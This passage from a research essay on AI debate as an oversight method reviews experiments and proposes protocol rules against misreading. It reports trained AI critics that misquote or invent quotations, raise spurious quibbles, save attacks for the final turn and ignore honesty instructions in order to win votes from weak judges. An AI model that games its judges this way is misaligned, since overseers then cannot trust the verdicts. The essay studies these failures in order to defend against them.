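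Dishonest debaters can also learn to be careful. If training cuts their rate of apparent contradictions to 5% while the honest debaters' rate stays at 10%, loose wording becomes a sign of honesty. The same judge, who still treats it as proof of lying, will be wrong about 68% of the time when exactly one debater slips.

In the train debate, the proposer equivocated and the critic misstated the proposer's claim. A judge who assumed that one of them never misled would probably rule against the debater whose fault they noticed first.

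### Instructions that reward silence

*How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) examines several instructions that sound sensible but reward the wrong behaviour. In the main example, two AIs add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. A debater should split the list in half and state the sum of each half, so that the opponent can challenge one of the sums.

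A judge who votes for the answer that seems more likely to be true may give a debater no credit for exposing a false step, because that doesn't show that the debater's own answer is right. The judge may also ignore the second speaker's objections if they expect the first speaker to have chosen the correct answer. A judge who treats every unanswered claim as true does no better, because this rewards whoever speaks last.

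If the first debater to say something false lost instead, the safest strategy would be to say almost nothing. A debater who said that the total is 92 and refused to break it down would give the judge nothing to check. Debaters would also benefit from being ambiguous. Saying "The line is reliable" would be safer than defining "reliable", because every added detail might turn out to be false.

Christiano replied that the judge's trust in an unchallenged claim should depend on how much debate remains. If some remains, the judge can assume that the debater could have defended the claim for that long. If none remains, the judge should accept only what is self-evident or well supported, so a debater who explains its answer beats one who doesn't. By then, Christiano's team was giving judges a milder instruction, to assume that both answers were reasonable, and reported that the more helpful debater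 usually won. This instruction keeps judges from treating loose wording as a lie, but they must largely decide for themselves what counts as "helpful".

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, thought judges should give their honest probability for each answer. If the judge gives the two answers probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first debater's reward is p₁ − p₂ and the second's is p₂ − p₁. A judge who thinks both answers are right under different readings can give them similar probabilities, so neither debater gains much by guessing the judge's interpretation. But abramdemski objected that debaters who give the same answer produce no training signal, and that they may agree on a bad answer early in training.

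### Judges who already have an opinion

People's existing beliefs affect how they read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them. One claim in the paper is that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Somebody who believes that masks work might read "less effective" as "ineffective" and reject the claim because of that misreading.

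The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both and could cite sources, and the judges could ask it questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

The paper highlights a benefit of 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, which is the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The difference was large for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates, so the presence of an opponent seems to have helped them keep their correct answers. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

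Judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, though less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the experiment where individual judges answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

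The debate group started below 50%, so its members would have improved even if the debate had just confused them into guessing. Guessing could explain a little over half of the gain, but not the rise above 50%. Other judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but Carro and colleagues had too few judges to rule out guessing.

Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but this would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong.

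### AI judges that take the critic's word

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges weaker than the debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they could lose more from a persuasive case for the wrong answer than they could gain from a good case for the right one.

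They also instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before a debate to 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt told the models to keep to the assigned perspective but also to revise it if they met strong enough reasons, so a model that stuck to the false belief may have misjudged the debate or may just have been following the instruction to keep to its perspective. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular people, which reached 78.5% accuracy, against 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona.

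Elasky and colleagues examined how AI judges used critiques. Some judges worked through the problem and checked whether the objection was right, while others summarised the critique and treated it as expert testimony. The table shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached the correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Checked after consultancy | Checked after debate | Did debate help? |
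|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

In the last two pairings, adding a critic made the judge check less. When the critic gave only an opening statement, the rates fell to 16% and 25%. A judge that checks so little is easily misled by misreadings, because it would need to do the same kind of checking to discover that a critic had misquoted the proposer.

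The judges that checked were not always the ones that could solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its logic puzzles alone but checked nearly every time, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of its programming problems but mostly stopped checking when a critic appeared. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but a judge can apparently check an objection to an answer it couldn't have found itself.

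Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones in the pairings where debate helped, but only about as good as the judge in the two where it didn't. Because those two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that checked, the experiment can't show which matters more. A judge may also check less as training goes on. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their weakened judge wrote shorter and shorter responses during training, although the judge itself never changed.

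### Choosing a meaning without mentioning it

An AI judge can reason correctly and still misjudge an ambiguous answer. Suppose a proposer says x⁴ = 1 has two solutions. A judge that starts with complex numbers will find four and reject the answer, while one that starts with real numbers will accept it. If neither mentions the other reading, anyone who sees only the verdicts will think the judges disagree about the algebra.

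Asking the same judge several times may expose a misreading, but averaging the votes into a reward hides it again. If five of eight votes assume real numbers, the proposer gets 0.625, the same as if the judge had found a calculation difficult and leaned slightly towards accepting it. When Kenton and colleagues' critics won a few votes by quibbling over real and complex numbers, the judge may have adopted the critic's reading in some of its eight attempts and kept the proposer's in the others.

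A judge may also notice an ambiguity and rule without resolving it. It might write that "reliable" could refer to cancellations or delays, assume that the council meant cancellations, and accept the proposer's answer. If the protocol allows only "accept" or "reject", the judge cannot ask the council. Elasky and colleagues left out questions from the judge because these had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests. But they used programs and puzzles with a fixed correct output, where a judge seldom needs to ask what the question means.

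*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language summary of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, contains an accidental ambiguity. According to the summary, it mattered whether the critic was better than the judge, and whether judges checked a criticism for themselves instead of accepting it as "authority-based testimony". The next sentence is "The latter tended to emerge as model capabilities increased." A reader who takes "the latter" to mean "authority-based testimony" will conclude that stronger models are more gullible. The checking rates in the table suggest the reverse, so "the latter" must mean checking. A judge with only the summary could easily misread the sentence and have no reason to doubt that reading.

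None of these experiments measured how often AI judges miss another reading of a question, or notice it but don't mention it. Telling judges to say when a question seems unclear would help with the second failure but not the first. It would also depend on the models' sense of what is unclear, which Dong and colleagues found unreliable on policies chosen to mislead it.

### Can a jury correct a shared mistake?

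Combining judges' votes should help if they misread in different ways, but some misreadings are common to most judges. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased and context-sensitive judgement, limited attention, and the difficulty of checking claims without expertise. A judge who reads quickly in an unfamiliar field faces all three.

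A second paper from 2026, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, applies the concern to debate. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also warns that adding members to a jury will not remove a bias they all share.

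The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses a similar worry by changing the debate instead of the judge. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. If ε is 1%, the judge may be wrong on up to 10 of 1,000 questions, and a debater needs to find only one of them. The post suggests letting the critic tamper with some of the judge's answers, so that the proposer can't rely on an argument that depends on one or two mistakes.

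Carro and colleagues reanalysed the earlier experiments by grouping people who had read a debate into juries and taking a majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

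Juries of AI judges did worse. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief and others a false one, then had panels of three vote or discuss. Voting left accuracy close to 50%. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels where most judges started with the true belief abandoned correct answers during discussion.

The panels mainly followed the majority. When they had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority only 5%. In panels of three that could disagree at the end, minority judges gave up a correct answer more often (25.8% of the time) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%).

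When seven judges came from several companies' models and had different demographic personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. Discussion slightly lowered accuracy in panels of seven copies of one model. The experiment changed the models and the personas together, so we can't tell which helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to its final accuracy. Copies of a model are likely to misread a sentence in the same way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises a similar concern about AIs that do research, whose errors may be more correlated than those of human researchers because the AIs share weights and training data.

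A larger jury can also make an ambiguous question look settled. Suppose 60% of potential judges take "reliable" to mean that trains are punctual, the rest take it to mean that trains run, and the critic argues from the first meaning. One judge picked at random will rule for the critic 60% of the time. The majority of a seven-judge jury will do so 71% of the time, and the majority of a 101-judge jury about 98% of the time. With the largest jury, the critic wins almost every debate because it adopted the more popular meaning, even though the question is as ambiguous as before.

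The size of the majority preserves some of the information that the verdict leaves out. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether AI judges kept to their verdicts when questioned again or challenged. They often changed them, and the strength of a jury's majority helped predict when. The council could at least tell from a vote of 61 to 40 on the branch line that something was wrong, but not whether the jurors disagreed about the trains or about the word "reliable".

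These tests were also easier than the situation Voudouris, Witte and Akata had in mind. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended statements the researchers had written in advance, and no training had rewarded them for fooling a particular jury. Training against a mixed panel would reward a debater for finding misreadings that the panel's members share.

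## Which rules would protect a debate against misreading, and what do they cost?

Choosing better judges won't be enough if debaters learn to find the misreadings their judges share. A developer can also change the rules to make misreading harder or less useful to debaters. Researchers have tested a few rules, mostly on debaters who weren't trained to evade them, and philosophers and competitive debaters have proposed others. Each rule has a drawback, usually that following it takes extra words, and most give debaters something new to abuse.

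### Agreeing on definitions first

The council could have avoided most of the trouble over "reliable" by defining the word before anyone answered. Under a rule requiring this, the debaters list the words in the question whose meaning could change the answer, and whoever asked the question picks a meaning for each. This prevents verbal disputes about the question and stops a proposer from waiting for an objection before deciding what the question meant.

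In the reading-comprehension debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, judges misinterpreted the question in 17% of the debates they got wrong, which is only about four debates. But everyone knew the right answer was the one the question's writer had marked as right, so they could resolve an ambiguity by guessing what the writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues point out that a system answering real users can't do this. They suggest, but haven't tried, letting debaters get information from the judge before committing to an answer. They also warn that debaters might talk a judge into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. It would be safer to let debaters list the possible meanings but not argue for one.

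Somebody still has to notice which words need defining. Barnes and colleagues didn't discover that several of their physics questions were underspecified until they tried to construct dishonest arguments and found a reasonable case for a different answer. Before a debate, a developer could have a model argue for each rival answer, then check whether the best case for the "wrong" one depends on reading the question differently.

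A debater could game the rule by leaving the word it plans to exploit off its list, or by burying it among twenty harmless ones. The protocol could forbid debaters to dispute the meaning of any word they failed to list, but this would punish honest debaters who didn't foresee the problem. A list made at this stage also can't cover the answer's wording, because nobody has written the answer yet.

### Quotations that a program can check

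Michael and colleagues gave debaters 750 characters a turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. Their software highlighted exact quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built a similar tool for AI debaters that compares each quotation with the story and labels it verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only the verified ones.

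Khan and colleagues tested the tool with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, letting debaters use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments, because arguments alone made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to lie. On balance, then, the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side. This result is the clearest experimental support for any rule against misreading, but Khan and colleagues kept the prose because people find it more natural to read. The labels didn't always work, since AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions. Deleting those quotations before the judge sees them would be simpler than asking it to ignore them.

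The tool compares quotations with a source, and the same comparison would work for quotations of a proposer's earlier turn. Invented quotations, which critics produced in training when the judge was very weak, would fail this check every time. In the 2019 physics debates, a debater could number any piece of text and refer to it by that number, and the judge could trust that the number stood for those exact words. Numbering also makes corrections shorter. The proposer in the train debate could have written "Sentence 1 gives a cancellation rate" instead of using 40 words to explain what it had said.

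But a program that compares strings of text can't check whether a quotation is fair. A critic could quote "the line is reliable" from "I do not think the line is reliable", and the program would verify it. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, though debaters can misuse whole sentences too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to win debates about stories using verified quotations, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. One of their published debates is about why a family is travelling together. The first debater says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a woman called Reba saying they can have all the babies they want. The second says they are travelling to make money, and quotes Grampa boasting that he once made a hundred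 million dollars.

Both quotations are genuine, but neither includes the family's reason for travelling. Each debater still claims that the story explicitly states the answer that debater is defending, then accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation. Both accusations are fair, so they don't help the judge choose.

Checked quotations also favour answers that a sentence or two can prove. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. A claim about a railway's whole log would often be hard to demonstrate this way.

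### Restating a claim before attacking it

Checking quotations does not protect against a critic who paraphrases. Dennett, following Rapoport, advises critics to restate an opponent's position before criticizing it, and a debate could add the requirement that the opponent approve the restatement. In AI debate, the critic would restate the proposer's point in one sentence and could attack that paraphrase only after the proposer accepted it.

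Neither of the 2026 training experiments on mathematics included this rule. Younis's experiments suggest that critics wouldn't adopt the practice unprompted, because accurate restatement won them no more support than saying nothing about the other side. The case for the rule is that it would prevent misreadings like the one in the train debate, where the proposer would have rejected the critic's "every train runs and nobody is ever late."

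If the critic needs the proposer's permission to attack, the proposer can avoid losing by always refusing. One remedy is to give the critic two attempts at a sentence the proposer will accept, then make the proposer write the sentence itself. The critic may attack either that sentence or the original words. Refusing would then gain the proposer little except the chance to word its claim more cautiously, and the judge would see both versions. For example, if the proposer said it had claimed only that the operator cancels fewer trains, the critic could agree and point out that this doesn't get commuters to work on time.

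A proposer can also make the opposite mistake and accept a bad restatement, as Susan did in Stevens's example. A model might do this if it can't see its earlier reasoning. The exaggerated version would then count as the agreed one. Asking a saved copy of the proposer, as in cross-examination, would help only if the copy still had that reasoning.

Restatements also use up words. Two 30-word attempts would take 60 of a critic's 100 words, so the protocol would have to allow extra words for them. Critics would then be tempted to use the extra words to argue ("the proposer asserts, without evidence, that...").

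### A formal charge of ambiguity

An opponent can restate an ambiguous claim accurately and leave it just as ambiguous. Van Laar's *Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective* (2001) proposes a procedure for this. The opponent raises a *point of order*, a complaint about how the discussion is going rather than about its topic, and sets out the possible readings. The speaker picks a clearer wording, the old sentence is *disqualified*, and the discussion carries on. Van Laar compares using an ambiguous sentence to a nasty tackle in football, which breaks the rules and can be punished by the referee, but is still part of playing football. Using the sentence again after it has been disqualified is like putting a second ball on the pitch, because whoever does that has stopped playing the game.

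Van Laar doesn't ban ambiguity outright, because speakers can't always know how others will read them. In one example, based on a Dutch court case, W.B. had been drinking and had a suspended licence, so he walked beside his car and pushed it towards a car park with the engine running. Van Laar imagines him telling a police officer that he can't be convicted because he isn't driving. The officer replies that he isn't driving in the strict sense, but that the law uses a wider one. W.B. may never have thought of the wider sense, but his argument fails on both readings, since he can be convicted without driving in the strict sense, and he is driving in the wider sense. Van Laar reserves the more serious charge of equivocation for arguments like this.

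In AI debate, the charge would work against a proposer who switches between two senses, and unlike cross-examination it wouldn't require copies of any debater. It is weaker than cross-examination because the speaker chooses a meaning after hearing the complaint and can pick whichever suits it at that moment, though it can't change that choice later.

A critic with no substantive objection could also misuse the charge of ambiguity. Critics in training already quibbled about whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers, and a formal procedure would give such quibbles official standing. Van Laar calls a charge bad if the ambiguity makes no difference to the discussion. Van Laar's later paper *Ambiguity in argument* gives the parties ways to examine whether a charge was appropriate, to discourage nitpicking and excessive precision. A simple version for AI debate would require the critic to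 write out both readings and show that the argument or the answer depends on which one the proposer means. The quibble about complex numbers would fail unless the critic could show that including them changed the answer. Van Laar's proposals are formal models of how people ought to argue, so it is still unclear whether a weak judge could rule on such charges.

### Word limits

Length limits have the best supporting evidence from training, since critics with no length limit overwhelmed the judge. Khan and colleagues saw the same weakness in judges before any training. They told debaters in a tournament to write 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments won more often, even though they were not better. For their main experiments, they asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

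Kenton and colleagues enforced their word limits by subtracting reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, but at 150 the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and occasionally dominated the debate. This suggests that the exact number matters less than having a limit.

A length limit leads debaters to leave out qualifications, which makes misreading more likely. Exempting text that a program has copied from the transcript would help a little, since a misquoted proposer could then reproduce its own words without using up its limit. Paraphrases should still count, or debaters would put their arguments in them.

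### Who has the last word

In one of the 2026 training experiments, critics learned to save their attack for the final turn. The researchers suggested having both sides write their last statements without seeing each other's, but had not yet tried it.

Other researchers have used simultaneous statements, though none presents them as a protection against late attacks. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. The judge saw nothing from a round until both had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have revealed which one that was. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues made every round simultaneous. Simultaneous statements protect only partially against late attacks, because a critic can still save a new accusation for the end, and now the proposer can too.

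American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and colleges, bans new arguments in the closing speeches. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor, recommends the format as a model. Two teams of two debate a proposition. In the high-school version, each speaker gives an eight-minute *constructive* speech to build the case, then takes three minutes of questions from an opponent, and later gives a five-minute *rebuttal*. Rebuttals may only continue arguments from the constructives, and judges know to ignore anything new. The affirmative team, which has to prove the proposition, speaks both first and last. In return, it has to answer two opposing speeches in a row halfway through.

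To enforce the ban, judges have to decide what counts as new. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater whose experiments with weak judges were described earlier, suggested a definition in reply to the post. Each side would present its whole case in its first speech, and judges would consider a later argument only if it answered something the opponent had just introduced. A critic could get around this by making a vague remark early, such as "the definitions need care", and developing it at the end.

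Requiring a complete case would also give up much of what makes debate attractive in theory. Elasky notes that the requirement shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which contains the problems with reasonably short proofs that a fast checker can verify using random choices. Barnes had made the same point, but thought that debates in practice might take this form at first.

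Elasky also mentioned *recursion payments*, an idea from Barnes and colleagues, in which a debater can give up some reward for another round. Suppose a false claim in the critic's last turn would reduce the proposer's reward by 0.25, and the proposer can give up 0.05 for another round. The extra round is worthwhile if the proposer has a better than one in five chance of undoing the damage. If both debaters want another round, one is chosen at random to give up the reward. But a critic can keep inventing false claims, and a proposer who answers five of them loses 0.25, as much as by leaving one unanswered.

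Extra rounds can also make AI judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in later rounds, but weaker judges got worse.

### Rewarding concessions

A critic in the DeepMind training runs earned no reward for admitting that a solution was correct, so it stopped doing so. Elasky remarked that conceding makes no sense in this kind of protocol unless something rewards it.

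The simplest reward for conceding that a solution is correct would be a fixed amount. A quibble that changes one of the judge's eight votes gains the critic 0.125, so the reward for conceding has to be higher, say 0.2. But the critic would receive the same 0.2 for conceding that a wrong solution was correct, so it would not report any real flaw that it expected to win only one vote. Those are the flaws a judge is least likely to find alone. Judges would reject fewer good answers but accept more bad ones, which is the worse error in training.

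A developer who knows the true answers to some of the problems could reward only correct concessions on those problems. If one problem in ten has a known answer and the critic can't tell which, the reward has to exceed 1.25 to be worth more than 0.125 on average. This might work in mathematics, but I find it harder to see where known answers would come from for questions like the council's.

The closest thing to a test is discouraging. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed debates to end in a draw, and the results were similar to or worse than those from training without an opponent. A draw differs somewhat from a concession, though, because a critic with a good objection can also accept one instead of trying to win.

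The 2019 physics debates had a more modest version without a penalty. A debater could concede one objection, which then became part of its own argument, and continue to defend the rest. The proposer in the train debate could have conceded the point about delays and reached the accurate answer that the line runs more of its trains but runs them later. This rule is sensible if somebody wants to use the final answer. It is riskier in training, where the developer keeps only the proposer's first turn, because a proposer could open with an exaggerated claim, make concessions until the claim was reasonable and still get the reward.

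### Penalties for spurious critiques

The alternative to rewarding concessions is to penalise bad objections. Suppose a spurious objection wins a share g of the votes, and the judge recognises it as spurious with probability c. If caught, the critic keeps the votes but incurs a penalty P. The critic gains g − cP on average, so the penalty discourages the objection only if P is greater than g/c. For a quibble that gains 0.125 and is caught half the time, P must exceed 0.25.

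Judges will also penalise some genuine objections by mistake. If they do this with probability w, an honest critic loses wP on average, so it should object only if it expects to gain more than wP in votes. The table shows this threshold when the penalty is at its minimum.

| Spurious critiques caught | Penalty must exceed | Votes an honest critic needs, if wrongly penalised 10% of the time | The same, if wrongly penalised 20% of the time |
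|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With the judge in the top row, an honest critic gains overall if it changes a single vote. With the judge in the bottom row, the penalty is larger than the most a critic can win in a debate, and an honest critic may need more than two votes out of eight to break even. If this judge wrongly penalises one genuine objection in ten, it penalises genuine and spurious objections equally often, so any penalty that discourages spurious objections also discourages genuine ones. Penalties therefore work worst with weak judges, who most need protection. The averages also overstate how well the rule works, because a subtle objection is more likely than an obvious one to be mistaken for a quibble.

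Penalties for lying can fall on honest debaters. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell their judges to punish every lie as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether somebody lied. The judges still tended to rule firmly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. In some debates they punished the honest debater, either because the dishonest one convinced them that the honest one had lied or because the honest one had misread the story.

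It also matters who gets the reward that a penalised critic loses. If it goes to the proposer, the proposer has a reason to call every critique spurious, and proposers in training were already making unfair accusations of misrepresentation. If it goes to nobody, the rewards no longer add up to a constant, and the theoretical results that depend on a zero-sum game may not apply. Penalising false accusations as well would discourage them, but it would also make honest proposers hesitate to complain.

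These difficulties mostly disappear when a program can detect the offence. A program can catch nearly every invented quotation and will hardly ever flag an honest critic, so a penalty slightly above 0.125 would deter a critic from inventing one worth one vote. A judge is still needed to identify misleading paraphrases and trivial objections.

### What human rule books offer

The best-known rules for reasonable argument come from *pragma-dialectics*, a theory developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. It treats an argument as a joint attempt to resolve a difference of opinion by testing the opinions in dispute. *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, by Jones, Delf and colleagues, adapts the theory's rules for students as another way to think about fallacies. The third rule forbids attacking a standpoint that the other party hasn't put forward, which covers straw men. The tenth forbids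 unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording. It also requires each party to interpret the other's words "as carefully and accurately as possible", which forbids deliberate misinterpretation.

A protocol designer could put both rules in the debaters' instructions. That probably wouldn't achieve much, because critics learned during training to ignore an instruction that they would fail in their role if they misled the judge. The rules describe how people behave when they want to resolve a disagreement. As Van Laar points out, they don't regulate accusations of breaking them, and debaters who want to win will fight over those accusations.

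The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* suggests that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith under agreed rules of engagement, and that opponents could help enforce those rules. Opponents would certainly look for violations, but they would have the same reason to invent them.

Policy debate has the advantage that generations of students have tried hard to exploit its rules. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* presents it as the product of decades of refinement. Two former debaters who now work on AI debate replied that such formats are more useful for showing how debate fails. David Africa, who has won and judged at the largest parliamentary tournament, described competitors speaking very fast and misusing phrases like "structural reasons" because judges reward it. Africa had seen something similar in experiments with AI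 debaters, and worried that training a model to argue aggressively might affect its behaviour elsewhere.

Elasky went further, saying that policy debate and one-against-one Lincoln-Douglas debate, the formats under the most competitive pressure, have kept only three rules: two sides, fixed speaking times and a topic announced in advance. Even then, debaters often don't discuss the topic. The post's author agreed that the arguments in policy debate are ridiculous, but thought this was a reason to refine the rules further rather than go back to simpler ones. In another reply, a commenter objected that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken self-play, so each one needs a strong justification.

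These recollections are not measurements, but they fit what happened in training. Of the three rules that survive in Elasky's account, two (the sides and the speaking times) need no judgement to enforce. Word limits held up in AI debate because they need no judgement either, but the instruction to be honest did not hold up. Even easily enforced rules can have odd effects. Many policy debaters respond to the time limits by speaking at about 300 words a minute, and the post asks whether models with a limited number of tokens would invent a compressed language. Practised judges can follow the fast speech, but a human judge might be unable to read the compressed language.

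### One debate under these rules

The train debate shows how the rules would fit together. The full protocol is a proposal, and the figures are invented. The right-hand column gives the basis for each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Both debaters list "reliable". Without knowing whom it helps, the council chooses "the share of scheduled trains that arrive within five minutes of the advertised time", so a cancelled train counts as a failure. | Proposal |
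| Answer | The proposer says the timetable has not made the line more reliable. (1) Punctual arrivals fell from 819 to 784 per 1,000 scheduled trains. (2) Cancellations fell from 90 to 20. (3) The timetable is to blame. A program checks the first two sentences against the log. | Evidence for checked quotations, from debates about stories |
| Ambiguity charge | The critic asks whether sentence 3 means that the timetable caused all of the fall or part of it, and shows that the answer depends on this. The proposer replaces it with "Shorter stops in the new timetable caused the whole fall." | Proposal, adapted from Van Laar |
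| Restatement | The critic tries "The timetable makes every train late", which the proposer rejects. It then tries "Shorter stops caused the fall from 819 to 784", which the proposer accepts. | Proposal |
| Critique | In under 100 words, the critic concedes sentences 1 and 2. It then quotes a log entry showing that a signal fault, unrelated to the timetable, delayed 50 otherwise punctual trains per 1,000. Without the fault, 834 would have been punctual. | Evidence from training for the word limit; the 2019 debates used partial concessions but did not test them separately |
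| Last statements | Both debaters write at once and may not add new arguments. The proposer says those trains would have been late anyway but quotes nothing. The critic points to the log entry again. | Proposal, though several experiments have used simultaneous statements |
| Verdict | The judge votes eight times, six of them for the critic. | Used in training |

The critic receives 0.75 and the proposer 0.25. The verdict is right, because the timetable alone would have raised punctual arrivals from 819 to 834. Neither debater could have won by guessing what "reliable" meant, and the critic withdrew its exaggerated restatement without any loss to the proposer.

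The penalty would matter in a different debate, where the log showed no signal fault and the proposer was right. The critic could concede and score nothing, or object that "shorter" is vague and perhaps gain one vote. With a penalty of 0.3 and a judge that catches half of all quibbles, the quibble would lose 0.025 on average, which is slightly worse than conceding. If the judge caught only two quibbles in five, quibbling would again be better than conceding.

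This run takes twelve turns by the debaters and a decision by the council, while the debates in the DeepMind training runs had two or three turns and no human involvement. A model could also learn to exploit each added turn. A developer who can't adopt all the rules should start with word limits and checked quotations, which a program can enforce, and keep the rest for questions where a person has time to settle the definitions and check the judge's rulings.
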